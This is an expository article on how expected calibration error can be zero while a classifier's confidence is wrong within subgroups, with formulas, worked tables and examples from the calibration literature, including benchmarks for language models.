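# How expected calibration error can be zero while a classifier's confidence is wrong within subgroups

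## Confidence, accuracy and expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises in one number how far a classifier's stated confidence departs from its actual rate of success. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as patients into those who have a disease and those who do not. Most modern classifiers attach a probability to each answer. A clinic might send every low-confidence diagnosis to a doctor and accept the rest without review, which is sensible only if the probabilities reflect how often the diagnoses are correct.

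To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one groups predictions with known correct answers by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions, and averages the differences. ECE can be zero even when the confidence is badly wrong for particular kinds of input. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives an example in which 60% of patients with a predicted cancer risk of 0.6 have cancer, but the rate could be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another.

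### Confidence and the true probability of being correct

A neural network that chooses among $K$ classes computes one raw number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the $K$ values add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest value, and that value is its confidence, $s$. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a classifier of iris flowers that outputs 70% for the species setosa, 10% for versicolor and 20% for virginica. Its prediction is setosa and its confidence is 0.7.

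Softmax guarantees the form of a probability and nothing more. Whether flowers like this one really are setosa 70% of the time is a fact about flowers. Write $q$ for the true probability of being correct, meaning the chance that the prediction is right given everything known about the input:

$$q(x) = P(Y = \hat{y}(x) \mid X = x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\hat{y}(x)$ the predicted class and $Y$ the actual class. $q$ need not be 0 or 1. For example, two patients with identical records can differ in whether they have the disease, in which case no classifier using only the records can be certain about either patient.

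Networks usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the actual class shrinks. With unlimited data, this penalty is lowest exactly when the outputs equal the true class probabilities, so training pushes $s$ towards $q$. But training sets are finite, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the penalty by raising its confidence, so its confidence tends to be too high.

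Nobody can determine $q$ from the data, because each input normally comes with a single outcome. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give the example of a meteorologist who forecasts a 0.7 probability of rain for a certain day. Whether or not it rains, that day's weather cannot show whether 0.7 was the right number. But one can collect all the days with a forecast of 0.7 and count how many were wet. Calibration is this long-run property, and it is easy to mistake for something stronger. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found this confusion in the research literature, where authors sometimes define or treat a calibrated classifier's confidence as the true probability for each input.

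### Perfect calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all inputs that receive confidence $s$, a fraction $s$ of the predictions is correct, and this holds for every $s$:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for all } s$$

So about 80 of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 should be right. The left-hand side is the accuracy at confidence $s$, which equals the average of $q$ over the inputs with that confidence, $E[q \mid S = s]$. The definition therefore requires only that these true probabilities average to $s$, and individual values can differ from $s$.

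The signed gap of a group of predictions is its accuracy minus its average confidence. A negative gap means overconfidence, and a positive gap means underconfidence. The sign convention varies in the literature. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, subtracts accuracy from confidence, so its positive values indicate overconfidence.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats. Its confidence matches its accuracy because it is right half the time, but its output doesn't help distinguish the dogs from the cats.

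With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in three ways. The definition above, top-label calibration, is the weakest because it concerns only the probability of the predicted class. Classwise calibration requires each class's probability, taken on its own, to match how often that class occurs. Joint calibration is the strictest. It requires that, among inputs given the same complete list of probabilities, the frequency of each class match its listed probability. From here on, "calibration" without a qualifier means top-label calibration. Gupta and Ramdas call this property "confidence calibration" and use "top-label" for a stricter one, which must hold separately for each predicted class.

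### The binned formula and the reliability diagram

A network's confidence can take any value between $1/K$ and 1, and two inputs rarely receive exactly the same one. There may be a single test input at confidence 0.8317, which is no basis for estimating an accuracy. The usual remedy is to pool neighbouring values. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals of equal width, called bins, and compute

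$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

The terms are as follows:

- $n$ is the number of test predictions.
- $B_m$ is the set of predictions whose confidence falls into bin $m$, and $|B_m|$ is how many there are.
- $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those predictions that are correct.
- $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

The difference inside the absolute value is the bin's signed gap. Taking the absolute value means that overconfident and underconfident bins both add to the total, and the factor $|B_m|/n$ weights each bin by its share of the predictions.

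Suppose we test a classifier on 100 inputs and group its predictions into ten bins by confidence. The classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of the inputs and gets 54 of them right. It assigns a confidence of 0.6 to the other 40 and gets 20 right.

| Confidence | Inputs | Correct | Accuracy | Signed gap | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
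| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Confidence matches accuracy in the bin with 60 predictions and is 10 points too high in the bin with 40, so neither bin has a gap of 4 points.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, one point lies on the diagonal at (0.9, 0.9) and the other lies below it at (0.6, 0.5). ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

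The diagram alone does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, so *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends printing a histogram of the forecasts with it. These counts can be very uneven. When Gupta and Ramdas tested ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the ten-class photograph collection CIFAR-10, nearly 92% of its predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or more. With ten equal-width bins, all of those predictions fall in the top bin, so the network's ECE depends mostly on the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin.

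A more accurate classifier can also have a higher ECE. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small, older network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet had a lower error rate than LeNet (27.8% against 44.9%) but a higher ECE (16.5% against 4.9%). Across most of the image and text datasets they tried, ECE before any correction was between about 4% and 10%.

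### What an ECE of zero can mean

The binned formula estimates something that involves no bins. The population ECE conditions on the exact confidence and averages over the whole distribution from which inputs come:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pop}} = E\Bigl[\,\bigl| P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid S) - S \bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, write a hat over the binned ECE to distinguish it from the population ECE. The distinction matters most when the value is zero. A population ECE of zero means the classifier is perfectly calibrated, except possibly at confidence values that never occur, whereas a binned ECE of zero means only that accuracy equals average confidence within each bin.

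Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.88, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.82. Both halves fall into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85. The binned ECE is therefore 0, although the population ECE is 0.06.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can make the calibration error look smaller than it is but never larger. For any choice of bins, and any model whose outputs vary continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, there is some distribution of data on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. Their experiments suggest that binning also understates the error in practice, though by less. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and adjusted its confidences with a standard correction.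 With 15 bins, its calibration error (the root-mean-square kind, explained below) appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins raised the figure to at least twice that.

On a finite test set, a second effect, sampling error, has the opposite tendency and pushes the estimate up. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes binned ECE as biased and inconsistent, where inconsistent means that more data need not bring it to the population value. So an experiment that reports an ECE near zero supports the binned statement directly, but it supports the population statement only if accuracy varies little within the bins.

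### From weather forecasts to language models

Meteorologists checked probabilities this way long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table, published by Hallenbeck in 1920, that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so the forecasts in that bin were somewhat too low. Research on forecast verification produced the formal theory in the 1970s and 1980s. Murphy (1973) and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) are among the usual citations for calibration, and later authors credit the reliability diagram either to DeGroot and Fienberg or to Murphy and Winkler (1977).

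Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), together with the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin rather than the average. Most authors cite the same researchers' 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which contains the same formula. Both papers use two classes and ten bins, and compare the average predicted probability of the positive class with the share of positive cases. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that this left open how to draw the bins and how to handle more than two classes. Guo and colleagues (2017) settled both questions by using equal-width bins and the confidence of the predicted class, and most later work on neural networks has followed them.

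The measure is also used for language models because the formula needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. Confidence is the harder of the two to determine. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probability that a model assigns to the text of its answer, the confidence it states in words when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can differ for the same model, so an ECE figure depends on both the model and how its confidence is measured.

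ECE comes first among the standard metrics that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense review. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) likewise calls it the most common measure of model calibration, and *ConfidenceBench* applies it with ten bins to models of the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families. Some benchmarks prefer a close relative, the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares each bin's gap, takes the weighted average and then the square root:

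$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \bigl( \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more influence. The worked example above has an ECE of 0.04 and a root-mean-square error of about 0.063. On the same bins, one is zero exactly when the other is, so a zero root-mean-square error gives no more information than a zero ECE.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, describe calibration as the de facto standard for judging a language model's confidence. They use the root-mean-square version of calibration error with 20 bins, and their results vary greatly with how they measure confidence. On 1,500 short factual questions, one Qwen model had an error of 0.25 when they sampled 16 answers and counted how many agreed. The error was at least 0.70 when they asked the model for a probability or had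 it judge its own answer true or false.

Expected calibration error is standard among researchers who study calibration, but it does not seem to be standard in the industry. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

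## How opposite errors cancel at the same confidence

### The average comes before the absolute value

Expected calibration error can be zero even when a classifier's confidence is wrong for every input. The formula groups inputs by confidence, averages the signed errors within each group, and only then takes the absolute value. If confidence is too high for some inputs in a group and too low for others, the errors offset each other in the average.

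In an example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a classifier predicts cancer for 100 patients, each with confidence 0.6. Half of the patients are certain to have cancer, and the other half each have a true probability of 0.2. We expect 50 + 10 = 60 cases, so the accuracy is 0.6.

| Patients | Confidence $s$ | True probability $q$ | Signed error $q - s$ | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
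| 50 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

ECE is the absolute value of the average signed error, which is 0. The average absolute error is 0.4, because the confidence is off by 40 percentage points for every patient.

The same holds in general. Since the accuracy at confidence $s$ is the average true probability $E[q \mid S = s]$, we can rewrite the population ECE and compare it with the average absolute error:

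$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pop}} = E\Bigl[\,\bigl| E[\,q(X) - S \mid S\,] \bigr|\,\Bigr] \;\le\; E\bigl[\,| q(X) - S |\,\bigr]$$

The inequality holds because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. The two sides are equal only when no two errors at the same confidence have opposite signs. If the true probabilities in the example were 0.5 and 0.3, a confidence of 0.6 would be too high for both halves, and the ECE and the average absolute error would both be 0.2. Perfect calibration makes the left side zero, but the right side is zero only if $q = s$ for every input.

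A classifier can be highly accurate and still have errors that cancel. Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that outputs only two scores, 0.2 and 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as any classifier could be, yet every score differs from the true probability. This is possible because accuracy depends only on whether the score and the true probability fall on the same side of the decision threshold.

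Errors can cancel between predictions with different confidences in the same bin, between different predicted classes at the same confidence, or between inputs that differ in some other way. Narrower bins help only with the first kind of cancellation.

### Different confidences in one bin

In the earlier example of a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the predictions at 0.82 had a signed gap of +0.06 and those at 0.88 had a gap of −0.06. Splitting the bin at 0.85 raises the binned ECE from 0 to 0.06, which equals the population ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model outputs 1/4 or 3/4 equally often although the outcome is always a fair coin flip. The model's true ECE is 1/4, but the binned ECE with a single bin is 0.

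Kumar and colleagues use the same idea to prove that the true error can be 0.49 while the binned error is 0. They spread the model's outputs evenly over a very narrow band around 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens when the output is in roughly the lower half and never when it is in the upper half. They choose the dividing point so that the event's frequency in the bin equals the average output. But at any exact output the event is either certain or impossible, so an output near 0.5 is wrong by almost 0.5.

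Their argument also shows that, with unlimited data, splitting bins can raise the binned error or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits each old bin in two, but going from 10 to 15 creates some bins that straddle an old boundary, so the error could fall even though the bins are narrower.

Narrower bins each contain fewer predictions, so with limited data the estimated error is less certain. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) quantifies this for a statistical test of calibration. For a small binned error of fixed size $\epsilon$, $n$ predictions and $N$ bins, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to $n\epsilon^2/\sqrt{2N}$. Once the bins are narrow enough to separate the opposite errors, using four times as many bins requires twice as many predictions to keep the same ratio. Kumar and colleagues had this problem.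 They found the rise on ImageNet using 25,000 test pictures. On 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, where the model was also more accurate and the error smaller, the uncertainty was too large for a firm conclusion.

### Different predicted classes at one confidence

Suppose a classifier labels 200 photographs, each with a confidence of exactly 0.8. It predicts "cat" for 100 of them and is right 95 times, and it predicts "dog" for the other 100 and is right 65 times. Its overall accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 0.8, so its ECE is 0. But it is underconfident by 15 points when it predicts a cat and overconfident by 15 points when it predicts a dog. Narrower bins cannot separate these predictions because their confidence is identical.

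Gupta and Ramdas explain why this matters to the person who receives the prediction. A patient learns that she most likely has disease D, with probability 0.6, and that the classifier is calibrated. This tells her that, among all patients given a probability of 0.6 for some disease or other, 60% have the disease named to them. What she wants to know is how many of the patients told "disease D, 0.6" have disease D, and that could be 20% or 100%. This is the reason for the stricter definition of Gupta and Ramdas, which in symbols is

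$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid S = s,\ \hat{Y} = k) = s \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } k$$

One argument for grouping by both prediction and confidence is that a classifier always reports them together. By this stricter standard, the calibration error for the cats and dogs is 0.15.

They found the same pattern in a trained network, a ResNet-50 tested on CIFAR-10. In the confidence bin from 0.5 to 0.6, average confidence was 0.545 and accuracy was nearly the same. But within that bin, accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one of the ten classes and about 0.9 when it predicted another. In the top bin, confidence and accuracy differed by about 0.01 overall, but by about 0.05 for one class that made up roughly 8% of all test predictions. Across four network designs, the stricter error was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

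The extreme figures come from a bin with few predictions, since only about 8% of the predictions had a confidence below 0.9. Some of the increase in total error may also be sampling noise, because splitting each bin by class leaves fewer predictions in each cell, and the absolute values of random gaps add up rather than cancel. The gap in the top bin is better evidence because it is based on many more predictions.

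### Different inputs with the same confidence and class

In the cancer example, the classifier gives all 100 patients the same predicted class and the same confidence, so using narrower bins or splitting by predicted class would not change the result. The two halves might differ in age, in the hospital that took the scan, or in anything else about the input.

More data does not help either. Compare two populations in which the classifier always predicts cancer with confidence 0.6:

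- In the uniform population, every patient has a true probability of 0.6.
- In the mixed population, half of the patients have a true probability of 1.0 and the other half 0.2.

The prediction for a patient drawn at random from either population is correct with probability 0.6. If we record only confidence and correctness, both populations give the same kind of list, in which every confidence is 0.6 and a random 60% of the predictions are correct. No calculation on such a list can tell the populations apart, even with more patients or narrower bins. The reliability diagram, the root-mean-square calibration error and any other measure that uses only confidence and correctness have the same limitation. The opposite errors cancel because these measures group predictions by confidence alone.

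A model may predict heads with probability 50% because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. It is calibrated in both cases, but only in the first does it output the true probability. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows that a second, independent outcome for the same input would reveal the difference. Both outcomes would be positive in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases in the uniform population above, and in (1 + 0.04)/2 = 52% of cases in the mixed population. This test is possible when two people can label the same ambiguous photograph, but not when each patient has only one outcome.

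Noarov and Roth (2023) note that a predictor whose estimates are too low on some subset can still be calibrated if its estimates elsewhere are too high. The two groups can differ in size, because a small error across a large group can offset a large, opposite error in a small one. Among inputs given confidence 0.8, for example, the errors cancel if a tenth of the inputs have an accuracy of 0.35 and the other nine tenths have an accuracy of 0.85.

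The errors don't have to cancel exactly for the overall calibration error to look small. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) generated 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters. In one cluster, the confidence equalled the true probability. In the other two, they moved the true log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) up or down by 1. At confidence 0.8, this makes the true probabilities about 0.92, 0.80 and 0.60. If the clusters are equally common at that confidence, the average is 0.77, so the overall gap is 0.03 even though two of the clusters are off by 0.12 and 0.20. The reliability diagram for all the data ran close to the diagonal, but the diagrams for the two shifted clusters did not. The shifts were chosen to balance, so the experiment shows that errors can cancel this way but not how often they do.

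### Calibration relative to a grouping

All of these cases fit one definition. A grouping function $\Phi$ assigns each input to a cell, and a classifier is calibrated with respect to $\Phi$ if average confidence equals accuracy in every cell:

$$E[S \mid \Phi(X) = u] = P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \Phi(X) = u) \quad \text{for every cell } u$$

The corresponding error is the average absolute gap over the cells. The choice of $\Phi$ determines how much a value of zero means:

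| What the inputs in a cell have in common | What zero error means |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all inputs are in one cell) | Average confidence equals overall accuracy |
| Confidence bin | Binned ECE is zero |
| Exact confidence | Perfect calibration |
| Exact confidence and predicted class | The condition of Gupta and Ramdas |
| Exact confidence, predicted class and age | The same condition at every age |
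| Every known detail (one cell per distinct input) | $s = q$ for every input |

Each row splits the cells of the row above, so with unlimited data the error never decreases down the table. In the cancer example, the error is 0 in the first four rows. If the two halves of the patients differ in age, it rises to 0.4 in the fifth.

The requirement in the top row is weak. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, consider a model for two equally common classes that outputs 0.75 for half of the inputs and 0.25 for the other half. Its average output of 0.5 matches the frequency of the class. Swapping the outputs of any two equally common inputs leaves the average unchanged, so it would still match. The same is true of swaps within any cell.

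*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which each input's predicted probabilities must equal the class frequencies in its cell, so a model that meets it cannot vary its output within a cell. The two definitions agree about confidence when all inputs in a cell have the same confidence, as they do from the third row of the table down.

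### Which subgroups count

The definition leaves open which details to group by. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to the groups of women, people over 65 and diabetics, and accuracy at confidence 0.6 may differ between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within one chosen group therefore does not settle what a score means for a particular member of it. She adds that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, since for any other predictor one can form the group of people it gets wrong. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats the problem as less serious, because different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so one can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets one cares about.

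Nobody can tell who belongs to Hu's group of errors until the outcomes are known, unlike the group of women or of diabetics. Matta and colleagues use the same kind of group for language models. They take a model that is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions and select the questions it answered incorrectly. Accuracy on these is zero but confidence is above zero, so the calibration error is positive. They conclude that calibration on a benchmark guarantees nothing about subpopulations. That conclusion is correct, but the support for it comes from their other suggested divisions, such as topic, and not from the subset of wrong answers.

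Suppose a classifier's confidence always equals $q$, the true probability that its answer is correct. It answers 100 questions with $q = 0.8$, reports a confidence of 0.8 each time, and gets about 20 wrong. It appears overconfident by 80 points on the wrong answers and underconfident by 20 points on the correct ones, even though its confidence matches the true probability on every question. To pass a test that groups answers by whether they are correct, it would need a confidence of 0 for every wrong answer and 1 for every correct one.

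A subgroup $G$ defined by the input alone never produces this false alarm. Within it, the expected signed gap is

$$E[\,\mathbf{1}(\hat{Y} = Y) - S \mid X \in G\,] = E[\,q(X) - S \mid X \in G\,]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\hat{Y} = Y)$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The right side is zero whenever $s = q$, so a gap that remains with unlimited data is a real error in the confidence. The equation fails if membership depends on the outcome, because $q$ is then no longer the chance of a correct prediction among the selected cases.

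Forecasters have long known that grouping forecasts by outcome can mislead. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 random outcomes and compared an ideal forecast, which used the true mean of each outcome's distribution, with a biased one that added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the biased one. On roughly the largest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives an example from supermarkets, where any item that sold no units on a given day had a forecast above zero, so the forecasts for unsold items always look too high. Both papers recommend grouping by the forecast instead.

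For classifiers, this rules out grouping by actual class, because the actual class is the outcome, but allows grouping by predicted class. Grouping by question difficulty is acceptable if someone rated the difficulty beforehand, but not if "difficult" means that the model being tested got the question wrong.

However, a subgroup may be defined by information the classifier never received. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and knows things that an AI system does not. Even a classifier that uses the medical record as well as possible can be overconfident for patients whom such a doctor could have identified in advance.

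## Building a classifier with zero calibration error and wrong subgroup confidence

### One confidence for every input

The simplest way to get an ECE of zero is to measure a classifier's accuracy and report it as the confidence for every prediction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. All of its predictions fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. Suppose such a model answers 500 easy questions, each with a true probability of 0.95 of being answered correctly, and 500 hard ones, each with a probability of 0.45. We expect 475 + 225 = 700 correct answers, so a constant confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of 0. But that confidence is 25 percentage points too low for every easy question and 25 points too high for every hard one.

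A classifier can satisfy even joint calibration, the strictest of the three multi-class definitions, while its confidence is wrong within subgroups. *h-calibration* (2025) gives an example in which every CIFAR-10 picture gets a probability of 1/10 for each of the ten classes. The dataset has the same number of pictures in each class, so each class occurs a tenth of the time and the predictions are jointly calibrated, even though they are the same for a horse as for a truck.

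A constant confidence is easy to detect with other measures. Besides calibration, Matta and colleagues measure discrimination using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. When the confidence never varies, AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

A small change in the predictions can also turn an ECE of zero into a large one. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, $a$ and $b$. Input $a$ never belongs to the positive class and input $b$ always does. A predictor that gives both a probability of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated. If we change the probabilities to 0.49 for $a$ and 0.51 for $b$, each input forms its own group and the ECE jumps to 0.49.

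Błasiok and colleagues regard the jump as a flaw in ECE, because the new predictor differs by only 0.01 from a perfectly calibrated one. However, the true probabilities are 0 and 1, so the predictions were off by 0.50 before the change and by 0.49 after it. The original ECE of 0 is therefore the misleading figure if the aim is to measure how far the predictions are from the true probabilities. Binned ECE can also be 0 after the change, depending on the number of bins. With 10 equal-width bins, the edge at 0.5 separates the two predictions, but with 15, both fall between 0.467 and 0.533, and the binned ECE is 0.

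### Two confidences and the best possible accuracy

A classifier can have the same problem even when its output is informative. In the earlier example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, the classifier gives scores of 0.2 and 0.7, each an estimate of the probability of the positive class.

The following numbers produce a classifier of this kind:

| Score | Inputs | True probability of the positive class | Expected positives | Prediction | Expected correct |
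|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | Negative | 95 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.35 | 35 | Negative | 65 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.55 | 55 | Positive | 55 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.85 | 85 | Positive | 85 |

Of the 200 inputs with score 0.2, we expect 40 to be positive, or 20%. Of the 200 with score 0.7, we expect 140, or 70%. The classifier is therefore calibrated, even though every score differs from the input's true probability of being positive by 0.15. It makes 300 correct predictions out of 400 on average, and no other classifier could do better, because it already chooses the more likely class for each input.

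These errors are harmless if only the predicted class matters, but they can lead to wrong decisions when someone applies a different threshold to the score. Suppose the positive class is a disease and a doctor uses the score to order a further test for patients whose risk exceeds 0.3. The 100 patients with a true risk of 0.35 have a score of 0.2, so none of them gets the test, although about 35 of them are ill.

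### Measuring calibration error by a variable

To measure errors like these, we need to group inputs by something other than confidence. Kelly and Smyth choose a variable $V$, such as a patient's age, and compare accuracy with average confidence at each of its values:

$$\text{VCE}(v) = \bigl| P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid V = v) - E[S \mid V = v] \bigr|$$

For example, one of their classifiers for heart disease had an accuracy of about 79% and an average confidence of about 76% for patients aged 45, so the error at that age was about 3 percentage points. The variable-based calibration error (VECE) is the average over all values of the variable:

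$$\text{VECE} = E[\,\text{VCE}(V)\,]$$

The variable $V$ can be one of the model's inputs, a recorded detail the model never receives, or something computed from the input, such as the length of a text. If $V$ is continuous, one can estimate VECE by dividing its range into bins, as is done with confidence for ECE. If $V$ is the confidence itself, VECE equals ECE.

The variable can also be a category. VECE by difficulty is 0.25 for the 1,000 questions above, and VECE by predicted class is 0.15 for the earlier cat and dog photographs.

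### Near-zero ECE with a large VECE

Kelly and Smyth prove in Theorem 5.1 that for any number of classes $K$, there are classifiers and variables for which ECE is 0 and VECE is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2K}$. They prove it by constructing an example, which we can follow with $K = 10$.

Confidence lies between $1/K$ and 1, and the midpoint of this range is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2K}$$

which is 0.55 for ten classes. Kelly and Smyth let the confidence vary uniformly between $\gamma - \alpha$ and $\gamma + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a small number. With $\alpha = 0.04$, it ranges from 0.51 to 0.59. They also make confidence independent of $V$, so the average confidence is 0.55 at every value of $V$.

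Next, they split the inputs at the median of $V$ and choose an accuracy for each combination of low or high $V$ and low or high confidence:

| | Confidence up to $\gamma$ | Confidence above $\gamma$ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low $V$ | $1 - \alpha = 0.96$ | $1$ | 0.98 |
| High $V$ | $1/K = 0.10$ | $1/K + \alpha = 0.14$ | 0.12 |
| Average accuracy | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The four combinations are equally common, so the averages are simple means of the entries.

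The columns determine the ECE. In the left column, accuracy is 0.53 and the confidences are spread evenly from 0.51 to 0.55, so they differ from the accuracy by 0.01 on average. The average difference is also 0.01 in the right column, where accuracy is 0.57 and the confidences run from 0.55 to 0.59. The ECE is therefore 0.01, or $\alpha/4$ in general.

The rows determine the VECE. Average confidence is 0.55 in both rows, but accuracy is 0.98 in one and 0.12 in the other. The classifier is underconfident by 0.43 when $V$ is low and overconfident by 0.43 when $V$ is high, so

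$$\text{VECE} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2K} - \frac{\alpha}{2} = 0.5 - 0.05 - 0.02 = 0.43$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, ECE approaches 0 and VECE approaches 0.45. But the ECE in this example is positive for every positive $\alpha$, so the proof as written only shows that ECE and VECE can get arbitrarily close to the values in the theorem.

A classifier with constant confidence attains them exactly. Suppose it always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.55 and each of the other nine classes 0.05. If low and high $V$ are equally common, and the classifier is always right when $V$ is low and right a tenth of the time when $V$ is high, its overall accuracy is 0.55. The ECE is then 0 and the VECE is 0.45. The theorem is therefore correct as stated, and its limiting case is again the constant predictor.

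Such a classifier could have the best possible accuracy. For example, low $V$ might mean a sharp photograph whose class is obvious, and high $V$ a photograph so blurred that all ten classes are equally likely. No classifier could be right more than a tenth of the time on the blurred photographs.

With binning, the measured error can be zero without shrinking $\alpha$. This happens for every $\alpha$ if there is a bin edge at $\gamma$ and no other edge within the range of confidences. Each column of the table is then one bin. Average confidence is 0.53 in the left column and 0.57 in the right, which matches the accuracies, so the binned ECE is exactly 0 with unlimited data.

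With $K = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, 20 equal-width bins have an edge at 0.55 and give a binned ECE of 0. Ten bins also give 0, because all the confidences fall between 0.5 and 0.6, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.55. With 15 bins, one edge falls at 0.533, and the binned ECE is about 0.005. None of these bin counts reveals the subgroup error of 0.43.

### A general recipe

The examples so far use unusual classifiers, but one can build an example around almost any set of confidences. Start with the confidence $s(x)$ for each input, and define the true probability of being correct as

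$$q(x) = s(x) + \delta(x), \qquad E[\,\delta(X) \mid S = s\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } s$$

The shift $\delta(x)$ is the error in the classifier's confidence on input $x$. Because the shift averages to zero at each confidence, the accuracy at confidence $s$ is $s + 0 = s$, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a classifier makes 400 predictions, half with confidence 0.7 and half with confidence 0.9. At each confidence level, half the inputs belong to group A and half to group B. The shift is +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B.

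| Confidence | Group | Inputs | True probability $q$ | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 0.7 | B | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 0.9 | A | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.9 | B | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |

We expect 140 of the 200 predictions at confidence 0.7 and 180 of the 200 at confidence 0.9 to be correct, so the ECE is 0. Average confidence is 0.8 in both groups, but accuracy is 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B, so VECE by group is 0.1.

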